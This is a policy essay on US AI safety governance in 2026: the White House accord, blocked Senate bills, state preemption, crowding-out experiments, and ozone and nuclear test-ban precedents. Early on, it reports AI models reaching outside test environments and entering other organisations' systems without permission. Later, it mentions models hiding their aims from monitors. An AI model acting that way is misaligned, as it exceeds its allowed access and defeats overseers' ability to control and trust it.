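A year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for all AI, so the title does not refer to the far more capable systems that *AI 2040* tries to delay.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

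1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

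The summer's accidents seem to have shaped the text, and without them the companies would probably have promised something vaguer. Its clause on hacking follows disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

The accord sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and each company decides what its controls should catch. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI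 and the CIA to deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies that deceive the public.

At least two signers, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Amodei, described the accord as a start. David Sacks, who was not a signer, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took as a declaration that the job was done. The accord's text is consistent with both views. It includes the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The 2023 promises to Biden presented regulation as the expected next step. The 2026 accord presents it as a possibility, sets no date for it and makes nobody responsible for pursuing it.

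Meta signed the accord after refusing in 2025 to sign the EU Code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Both documents ask for outside evaluation, and Meta accepted the idea once no regulator could punish it for falling short. This suggests one reason companies like voluntary commitments. A supporter of such commitments could reply that the accord reached a company that the stricter Code had not.

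Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation but noted that other questions remained open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Han and colleagues' simulations of voluntary commitments are consistent with the Atlantic Council's conclusion, because the commitments worked only when somebody punished companies that broke them.

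The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance |

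These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because by January anyone can ask which companies have named an auditor. But Stan points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work, and the commitments remain voluntary. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House saying that the companies "will aim" to hold the board review, which is weaker than the wording for the other steps. The White House also did not say that anyone outside the companies would see the results.

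### Two blocked bills

On the day Trump signed the accord, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), which would have done much more than the accord. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls.

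The bill would require developers to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Trump's June order set this period at 90 days in its first draft and 30 in the signed version, but did not make access compulsory. Under the bill, developers would also have to adopt safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The details come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), which quotes Warner calling the request "as pared down as possible".

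The bill is more lenient than existing law in one respect. California law already requires reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger, although California's definition of an incident may be narrower. The board and the 45-day period would have been new.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He thought it would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress should not legislate hastily. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

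Roll Call does not mention the accord in its account of his objection. He also seems to have objected before the White House released the text, though it was public knowledge that the executives were meeting Trump that day.

The other blocked bill gives even less support to the idea that the accord replaced legislation. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had sought the Senate's agreement to his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill separate from the House one that followed the Hugging Face incident. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, citing the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an article that sides with him. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported the failure on 17 September, 12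 days before the accord was signed, so Paul could hardly have been relying on it.

Both senators were asking for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. If each of the 100 senators independently had only a 3% chance of objecting to a bill, at least one would object 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). So Warner's bill would almost certainly have failed whether or not six companies had signed the accord. If someone initially thought it equally likely that the accord had doomed the bill and that it had made no difference, learning that the bill failed should raise their probability that the accord doomed it from 50% to only about 51%.

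The better evidence about timing comes from negotiations over a different bill, the one Cruz mentioned. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce it within a week. Within a day, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that they were divided over how far to go.

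The draft would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a "duty of care" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). It would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The power to block releases would go beyond anything in the California law.

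*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported early on 29 September, hours before the White House meeting, that the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. "I'm frustrated by that," he added. The senators were already deadlocked over matters such as how strict the bill should be before the accord existed, so the accord did not cause the deadlock, though it may have made them more comfortable leaving it unresolved.

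### Politicians who cited the companies' promises

House Speaker Mike Johnson's response is stronger evidence that voluntary commitments can displace law, because he used the companies' promises to answer calls for legislation. After lunch with Trump and the executives, he resisted those calls and praised what he called an industry statement of principles with "robust internal controls". He promised lawmakers would keep deliberating but committed to no bill. A Speaker largely decides what the House votes on, so his satisfaction matters more than one senator's objection.

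That day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). When a reporter asked why people should trust tech leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The administration's new task force has 120 days, until around the start of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that the task force will try to limit regulation.

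But these officials had opposed most AI regulation long before the accord. Trump had weakened his own June order because he feared it would hold companies back, and House Republican leaders had doubts about even the fairly mild Great American AI Act. Someone who already opposes a law may cite a voluntary promise because it is the most respectable reason available. The accord probably changed what Johnson said that afternoon, but it is much less clear whether it changed which bills he would have allowed onto the floor.

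Other politicians saw the companies' efforts as a reason for law, or at least a first step toward it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the industry to work out which self-imposed rules it could accept, perhaps leading to some form of certification, and thought state legislatures could learn from the process. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, argued for Warner's bill by pointing to both recent safety incidents and the steps some companies had taken to address them.

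Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored the bill, drew the opposite conclusion from the companies' position. He asked whether firms heading for the biggest stock-market listings in history would regulate themselves if doing so hurt their share price. Josh Hawley published an op-ed that Tuesday calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. The accord evidently did not satisfy senators who already wanted binding rules.

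Undecided people would be more informative than any of these people, but the record from September contains few. A fairer test would follow lawmakers who said before 29 September that they were undecided about a federal safety law, and check whether they were less interested in one by January, after companies had hired their auditors. Researchers could collect such statements now, before people misremember their earlier views as matching their later ones.

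### Overriding the states

As long as Congress has not passed a federal safety law, the state laws are the only US laws that make a company's safety framework enforceable. Efforts to override them therefore directly affect whether voluntary practice will replace law.

In 2025 Cruz and the House Republicans tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Republicans split over the provision. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Thune opposing it, and Hawley signed her letter, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Blackburn briefly agreed to a five-year version with Cruz, then turned against it.

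That version exempted general laws, such as those on child safety and deceptive trade practices, as long as they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, argued in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that it would still cancel old state rules on robocalls, because those treat automated diallers differently from people. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

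Cruz returned in September 2025 with a "light-touch" framework that could also override state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a summary that an editor has not yet reviewed. None of this has repealed SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

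The proposed terms for overriding state AI laws have changed, however. The 2025 moratorium would have taken away the states' power and put nothing in its place. The Great American AI Act, drafted in June 2026, offered new federal duties in return for its three-year override. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care and a government power to block models. Supporters of an override have evidently concluded that they must offer federal rules in exchange, and the rules under discussion have become stronger. Alarm about AI probably explains part of this change. The state laws also contribute, because an industry facing several sets of state rules has a reason to want a single set from Congress.

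The state laws' own requirements are modest, but they can make a "morally binding" promise somewhat legally binding. A company covered by SB 53 must follow its published framework, including anything it says about outside assessors and internal governance. If OpenAI, for example, wrote the accord's auditor and board committee into its framework, California's attorney general could in principle penalise it for ignoring them, at least until the company published a revised version. If Congress overrode the state laws and left the accord as the only national standard, voluntary commitments would have taken the place of law.

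### What companies ask for and what they lobby for

Frontier companies now publicly ask for federal rules. Amodei has done so repeatedly, and in June 2026 OpenAI published its own proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*. In it, OpenAI presents companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and their partnerships with the government's AI testing centre as existing building blocks. The company therefore endorses the view that voluntary practice is a draft of law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint came out the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders, when the House draft was also circulating.

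OpenAI has at other times used voluntary agreements as an argument against separate state duties. In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company could then have met a state legal duty by signing a voluntary agreement that it might be free to leave. The legislature accepted only a narrow version of the idea, letting state officials accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if the federal rules are at least as strict.

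A year earlier, OpenAI had opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. There may be good reasons to want one national standard, such as the difficulty of complying with fifty different ones. But a company that asks each state to wait for Congress, knowing that Congress seldom acts, gets several years without state or federal rules.

Some of the industry's money has also gone into elections. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that favours a light national standard over state laws. The fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. OpenAI has said it does not fund the group, and Brockman's support is personal.

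Anthropic has spent money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safety rules. Less than two weeks later, it withdrew its promise to pause. On a generous reading, the company stopped relying on its own restraint and paid to promote rules that would restrain everybody. Critics could reply that the donation costs a tiny fraction of what a pause would, and that the rules may never be enacted.

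Sacks and other opponents suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that burden smaller rivals. That suspicion is hard to rule out, since sincere and self-interested requests for regulation can look identical. The specific rules a company supports provide a little evidence. A company seeking only an advantage would presumably prefer rules that don't hurt it, so its support for a clause that would is more convincing than any number of letters to Congress. None of the six signatories has yet had to accept an American law that could stop it from releasing a model.

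## What experiments and earlier treaties show

Most politicians who praised the White House accord had opposed AI regulation before it, so their reaction is weak evidence about whether a company's promise changes anyone's mind. A researcher could test this directly by choosing at random who hears about the promise and then asking everyone how much regulation they want.

No one appears to have published an experiment that measures how learning about an AI safeguard, or an AI company's commitment, affects support for regulation or a slowdown. The closest is in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Some then read that the company had safeguards to make the model less likely to suffer, and others read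 that it had none. Support for the project was about one point higher, on a five-point scale, among those who read about safeguards. Among AI researchers, 56% of those who read about safeguards supported the project, compared with 22% of those who read that there were none.

That is a large effect, but the safeguards protected the AI, not the public. Some of the gap may also come from people's alarm at reading that a company had no safeguards. Someone can approve of a project because it has safeguards and still want a law requiring them.

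Other AI surveys measure support for regulation but don't vary the safeguards. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests which features of a regulation people prefer, such as putting safety before innovation or making the rules international. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether trust in AI companies and in government predicts support for slowing AI down. A correlation wouldn't show that trust affects support, because people may trust companies because they already dislike regulation. The controlled evidence therefore comes from other fields, mostly environmental policy.

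### Companies that regulate themselves

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. In one, which Malhotra described for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), participants first said how much they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about voluntary steps that companies might take, and answered the question again. The companies promised to use either 70% or 30% recycled material in their containers, and either all or only half of the companies in the industry joined.

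Fairly modest promises reduced all three groups' support for the strict rule. The effect was strongest when every company joined, and the number of companies mattered more than how much they promised. This should worry anyone who hopes the White House accord will lead to a law, since six of the largest American developers signed it and it commits them to little.

A later paper, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023), repeated the whole-industry experiment and mostly failed to reproduce the result. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for companies' voluntary efforts in these areas.) It found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, and the drop was only marginally significant.

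Kim and colleagues also ran two new studies, with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the American population. In one, some people read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Some also read that the company supported, or opposed, a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles. The pledges made Coca-Cola look more moral and more credible, but had no significant effect on support for the law. They also did not make the company more persuasive when it supported or opposed the law.

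The other study was designed to make crowding out as likely as possible. Its topic was insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm opinions on the issue and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce the insecticides, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and everyone read arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about three points on a 100-point scale.

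The change seems to have been small because two larger, opposing effects nearly cancelled out. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose the regulations, and people who thought so supported the regulations more. But they also thought the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought that supported the regulations less. The disagreement about AI safeguards involves the same two effects.

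Results elsewhere are also mixed. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, found crowding out in Switzerland over how companies behave in other countries. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, studied whether companies that adopt practices such as cage-free eggs weaken or strengthen support for making them compulsory. Kim and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that a single company's commitment can moderately increase support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. The number of companies may explain part of the difference, because there is still reason for a law to cover competitors when only one company makes a promise, but a law seems unnecessary when the whole industry does.

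An experiment on AI would be easy to run. The three-point difference in the Walmart study was about a seventh of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two groups, a researcher needs about 770 people in each, or 1,540 in total. AP-NORC polled more people than that about AI in September 2026, when it surveyed 2,140 adults. One group could read a plain description of the accord before everyone answered the same question about a slowdown. A third group could read that only one company had signed.

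### A cheap remedy next to a costly one

Other experiments show stronger crowding out when people compare an easy policy with a painful one. In 2019 researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on whether a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding anything, lowers support for a carbon tax. The nudge enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out, and the tax was $40 per ton of carbon emissions.

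Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the simplest version, some could choose only whether to implement the tax, while others could implement the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later versions, everyone considered both policies, and the researchers varied which came first.

| Who took part, or what varied | Support for the tax when people saw it alone or first | Support when the nudge was also available or came first |
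|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| A repeat with a mild description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| A repeat that stressed higher prices | 46% | 38% |
| A nudge towards green energy | 45% | 26% |
| A nudge towards retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
| Order of the two policies, people online | 61% | 43% |
| Order of the two policies, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The two repeats, with the mild and the painful description, were not statistically significant individually, but the experiments taken together clearly show the same effect. Support for a carbon tax fell when the alternative addressed the same problem. The retirement nudge had no effect on that support, so people weren't simply reluctant to approve two policies at once.

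The 641 policy school graduates are probably the best stand-ins for legislators' staff. More than half had held jobs in which they influenced public policy, and the nudge reduced their support for the tax about as much as it reduced the general public's. Even participants who knew that the tax would do more than the nudge were less willing to implement it when the nudge was also an option. The researchers suspect that people exaggerate what the cheap policy can do because they want to avoid the expensive one.

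The last experiment tested a remedy suggested by this explanation. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers added that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax rose to 72%. It rose to 73% when they said instead that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither message made people significantly less willing to implement the nudge.

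A little extra information therefore restored support for the tax, but mistaken beliefs about the nudge can't fully explain why support fell. The nudge also weakened support among people who knew that the tax would do more, and the message about other taxes restored support without correcting any beliefs about the nudge. A company that announces a monitor could truthfully say that the monitor does nothing about a model that has learned to hide its aims. Companies have little reason to volunteer this, but a journalist or legislator could point it out.

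Stressing the tax's effect on prices cut support for it by 26 points, from 72% to 46%, while offering the nudge cut it by 8 or 9 points in the same experiment. A rule's cost therefore mattered about three times as much as whether an easier remedy was available, which favours the argument from cost. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed between 84% and 87% in the online version whichever policy came first. Advocates who raise a slowdown before they discuss monitors may therefore lose little support for the monitors.

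The comparison with AI is imperfect. A carbon tax raises people's own bills, while an AI slowdown would deny most voters benefits they don't yet have. Participants also made a hypothetical choice and saw both policies together, whereas voters may hear about a safeguard one month and a treaty a year later, and never connect the two.

### People who feel they have done enough

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down most of its reactors and asked the public to save electricity. Seth Werfel, then a Stanford graduate student, later asked about 12,000 people there whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions. According to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017), half of them also received a checklist to mark the energy-saving actions they had taken. Those who had filled in the checklist were about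 13% less likely to support the tax, whatever their political ideology.

Werfel varied whether people were reminded of the electricity they had saved. Both groups had presumably saved about the same amount, but one had just spent a minute counting up what it had done. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* adds that some people in the other group read a description of the campaign without a checklist. The checklist distinguished the groups, which suggests that people must think about their own contribution before it makes them complacent.

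Support for the tax did not fall significantly when the list contained a single, very easy item, such as having recycled something in the past week. It fell by 15% among people who also ticked a box saying they thought recycling was important, and it fell most among those who cared most about the environment. Werfel also tested whether people opposed the tax because the checklist made them feel morally good, but the results were inconclusive. His preferred explanation is that they thought the country had made enough progress. The checklist group also thought that individual action mattered more than government action, and ranked energy and the environment lower as a national priority.

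climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy* quotes a commentary by Kaitlin Raimi, of the University of Michigan, who considered the effects small but possibly large enough to decide a close election. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports a similar effect in agriculture, after its respondents thought about cheap ways of cutting emissions. But Gao (2019) found that people who adopted low-carbon technology became more concerned about climate change, not less. That study measured attitudes and not support for a particular policy, so it does not flatly contradict Werfel's.

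Of the crowding-out experiments, Werfel's probably applies least well to AI. Hardly any chatbot users have given anything up to make the chatbot safer, so few can feel that they have done their share. The people most likely to feel this way work at AI companies. An engineer who has spent a year building a safety monitor might think the company has done enough, but no experiment has tested this on engineers.

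### Which safeguards should calm people

Raimi (2021) reviewed the research in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* and concluded that crowding-out effects are often small and avoidable. They are weaker when people know how little the small action achieves, when the action resembles the policy, and when people see both as steps towards the same larger goal. Asking people to save energy to protect the environment can raise support for environmental policy, but asking them to do it to save money can lower it.

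On Raimi's account, promoting AI monitors should increase support for a law requiring them, because the two are nearly the same. Promoting monitors might well weaken support for a halt to training, which has much less in common with them. In one study Raimi describes, promoting plastic recycling to college students reduced their support for a fund for a campus nature reserve.

Raimi also discusses geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example by putting cooling particles into the atmosphere. Geoengineering resembles AI safeguards more closely than household recycling does, because experts would do the work and the public would only hear about it. Scientists have long worried that news of it will weaken support for cutting emissions. According to Raimi, telling people that geoengineering cannot solve climate change by itself reduces or removes this effect.

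Public suspicion of AI companies may also limit how much their safeguards reassure people. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of respondents thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. A third did not have enough information to say. Four in five wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system. People this distrustful may discount what a company says about its safeguards, although they could distrust its lobbying and still trust its engineering.

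Nobody knows how a change of three points, or fifteen, in survey answers would affect the chance that Congress passes a law. The public already favours more AI regulation than Congress has passed, and few voters consider the issue a high priority. A small loss of public support might change nothing, but the same loss of support among thirty senators might be decisive. Malhotra and colleagues found crowding out among officials, and the policy graduates dropped their support for the tax as readily as anyone else.

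### Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

Experiments measure opinion over a few minutes, while treaties provide evidence from decades in which companies and governments had money at stake. But there are few treaties, and each has many causes.

People who argue that cheap safeguards lead to regulation usually cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, spray cans and electronics cleaning. If the argument is right, substitutes for CFCs should have come before the treaty.

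Existing substitutes made it easier to ban CFCs in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Americans began to buy fewer aerosol sprays. Manufacturers already had pump sprays and other propellants, some of them cheaper than CFCs, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols with little trouble.

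CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely. Chemists had known some of the candidate molecules for decades, but the industry lacked an affordable way to make them in bulk, years of toxicity tests, and customers willing to pay several times the price of CFCs. In 1986, with international negotiations under way, DuPont said it could probably have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

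Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before any company was making the main substitute for CFCs in refrigerators on a commercial scale. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Within three weeks an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Commercial plants for the substitute opened around 1990. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

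The first serious rule therefore came before the substitutes for the hardest uses, and largely caused their development. Stricter rules came after the substitutes began to look practical. In 1987 it helped that DuPont, the company best placed to know, credibly said a substitute was feasible at a tolerable price. European producers suspected that DuPont supported controls because it had secretly developed replacements and wanted to sell them. Sacks and others suspect Anthropic of similar motives today.

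The precedent suggests that legislators can require AI monitoring before a low-overhead monitor exists. The expectation of a rule might do more to reduce the 20% overhead that OpenAI reports for its monitoring than another year of voluntary effort. Voluntary research can also be unreliable, since DuPont cut back its search for substitutes as soon as the threat of regulation receded.

Ozone was easier to regulate than AI for several reasons. American officials calculated that the benefits to the United States, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would greatly exceed the cost even if no other country joined the treaty. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, as with frontier AI, but CFCs were a small part of those companies' business. The producers also expected to sell the replacements to the same customers. No government thought a rival might gain a decisive military advantage by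 making more CFCs.

The ozone treaty supports the hope that better safety techniques will help pass rules on how companies deploy AI, and gives much weaker support to any plan to delay superintelligence. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, and a monitored model still does most of what customers want, so the comparison is reasonable for a law about monitoring. But a company that agrees not to build a more capable model for five years has nothing to sell in its place, and neither do its competitors.

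Many of the replacements were strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the protocol to reduce those as well.

### Listening for underground tests

Negotiations to ban nuclear testing are the closest historical parallel to a treaty limiting AI development. Two rivals wanted to restrain a technology each feared in the other's hands, and for years they disagreed about how to detect cheating. Seismology improved greatly over the same period, so the record should show whether better detection leads to agreement.

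In 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva and proposed a worldwide network of around 170 monitoring posts, with inspections of suspicious events. They hoped it would identify explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker signals than expected, so small bombs would be harder to tell from earthquakes. An American physicist then pointed out that a bomb in a large underground cavity would produce an even weaker signal.

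The only way to settle whether a doubtful signal came from a bomb or an earthquake was to visit the site. The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union, which regarded inspections as spying, would accept two or three. New seismic research suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes would be mistaken for bombs, which helped the Americans reduce their demand to seven, but the two governments never agreed on a number. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations without on-site inspections. The treaty still allowed tests underground.

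| Treaty | What it banned | Detection at the time | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Good above ground, poor for small underground tests | In force within ten weeks |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Good at finding tests of that size, poor at measuring them | In force in 1990 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | About one kiloton worldwide, and better in many places | US Senate rejected it in 1999; still not in force |

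The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19, ended most of the radioactive fallout that had been turning up in milk and children's teeth. It did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty, underground. The public movement against testing shrank once the fallout stopped, although the Vietnam War was also drawing away many of its campaigners. A complete ban took another 33 years. The treaty is a strong example for people who fear that safeguards reduce political will, because a partial measure removed the visible harm and much of the public pressure then faded.

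Detection then got much better. The US government paid for standard seismometers in dozens of countries, partly to prepare for a future test ban, and earthquake scientists used the same data to study the Earth. They learned several ways to tell bombs from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes some of the surrounding rock and pulls the rest. An explosion also makes weaker surface waves than an earthquake that sends equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. Anything that starts more than about ten kilometres down is too deep to be a bomb.

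In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that allowed underground nuclear tests of up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists could already detect Soviet tests of a few kilotons, so the limit was far higher than detection required. Both governments probably chose it because they still wanted to test.

Neither government ratified the treaty for 16 years, partly because of a real technical dispute over whether the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit. The old, cold rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so a bomb of the same power produced a seismic magnitude about 0.35 higher there. A tenfold increase in a bomb's power raises its magnitude by about 0.75, so an analyst who applied the Nevada formula without a correction would overestimate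 the power of a Soviet bomb by a factor of 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75), or nearly three. A legal 150-kiloton test would look like an illegal one of about 440 kilotons.

Many seismologists had worked this out well before the Reagan administration stopped accusing the Soviet Union of probable violations. In 1986 a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up instruments near the Kazakh site, which showed that access was possible when the Soviet government wanted it. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site. In 1990 they agreed on new measurement rules, including visits for the largest tests, and the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0.

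Better measurement helped, but Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to let foreigners in and the end of the Cold War probably mattered more. The instruments for measuring a blast from close by had existed for years before foreigners used them in the Soviet Union.

The comprehensive ban followed in 1996. Congress had stopped American testing in 1992, more because of the Soviet collapse than because of seismic monitoring. President Clinton backed a complete ban only after scientific advisers assured him that the weapons would stay reliable without explosions, and after he promised the weapons laboratories a large programme of simulations and experiments. That programme replaced testing roughly as the new coolants replaced CFCs. The treaty also set up an international network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and a procedure for on-site inspections. By then India objected to the treaty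 for reasons unrelated to detection, and it has never signed.

In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against. It needed 67 to pass, and only four Republicans voted for it. Opponents argued that the United States could not detect very small tests or bombs set off in cavities, and that American weapons might become unreliable without testing. The worry about cavities had some basis, because a 1966 American test in a salt cavity in Mississippi reduced the seismic signal about seventyfold, which would make a one-kiloton bomb look like about 14 tons. But it is hard to prepare a large cavity in secret and keep all the radioactive gas in. Partisanship and a hurried debate also contributed to the defeat, and some senators who disliked the treaty's terms had asked only to postpone the vote.

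As the instruments improved, opposition shifted to smaller and smaller explosions and to the separate question of reliability, which suggests that doubts about detection were not the main obstacle. In 2006 the new network detected North Korea's first test, which was less than a kiloton. The US National Academies reported in 2012 that monitoring had improved substantially since the Senate vote, but the Senate has not voted again.

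Better detection narrowed the disagreement over inspections before 1963 and settled the dispute over Soviet yields in time for the 1990 vote. It also allowed serious governments to negotiate a complete ban. In each case some leaders already wanted an agreement, and the technical progress made it harder for others to refuse. Governments that preferred to keep testing found another objection when better instruments removed one.

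AI verification starts from a worse position than nuclear test verification did. Seismic waves cross borders, so a country can detect its rival's tests from outside, while inspectors generally need access to a data centre to learn what its chips are doing. The task of detecting bomb tests also stayed the same while seismometers improved, whereas better algorithms let developers train a given model on fewer chips each year. But the seismometer network existed before a comprehensive test ban treaty because earthquake scientists had another use for it. AI verification tools might likewise stay in use through a long wait for a treaty if they also help companies protect their models from theft or show customers what a data centre is running.

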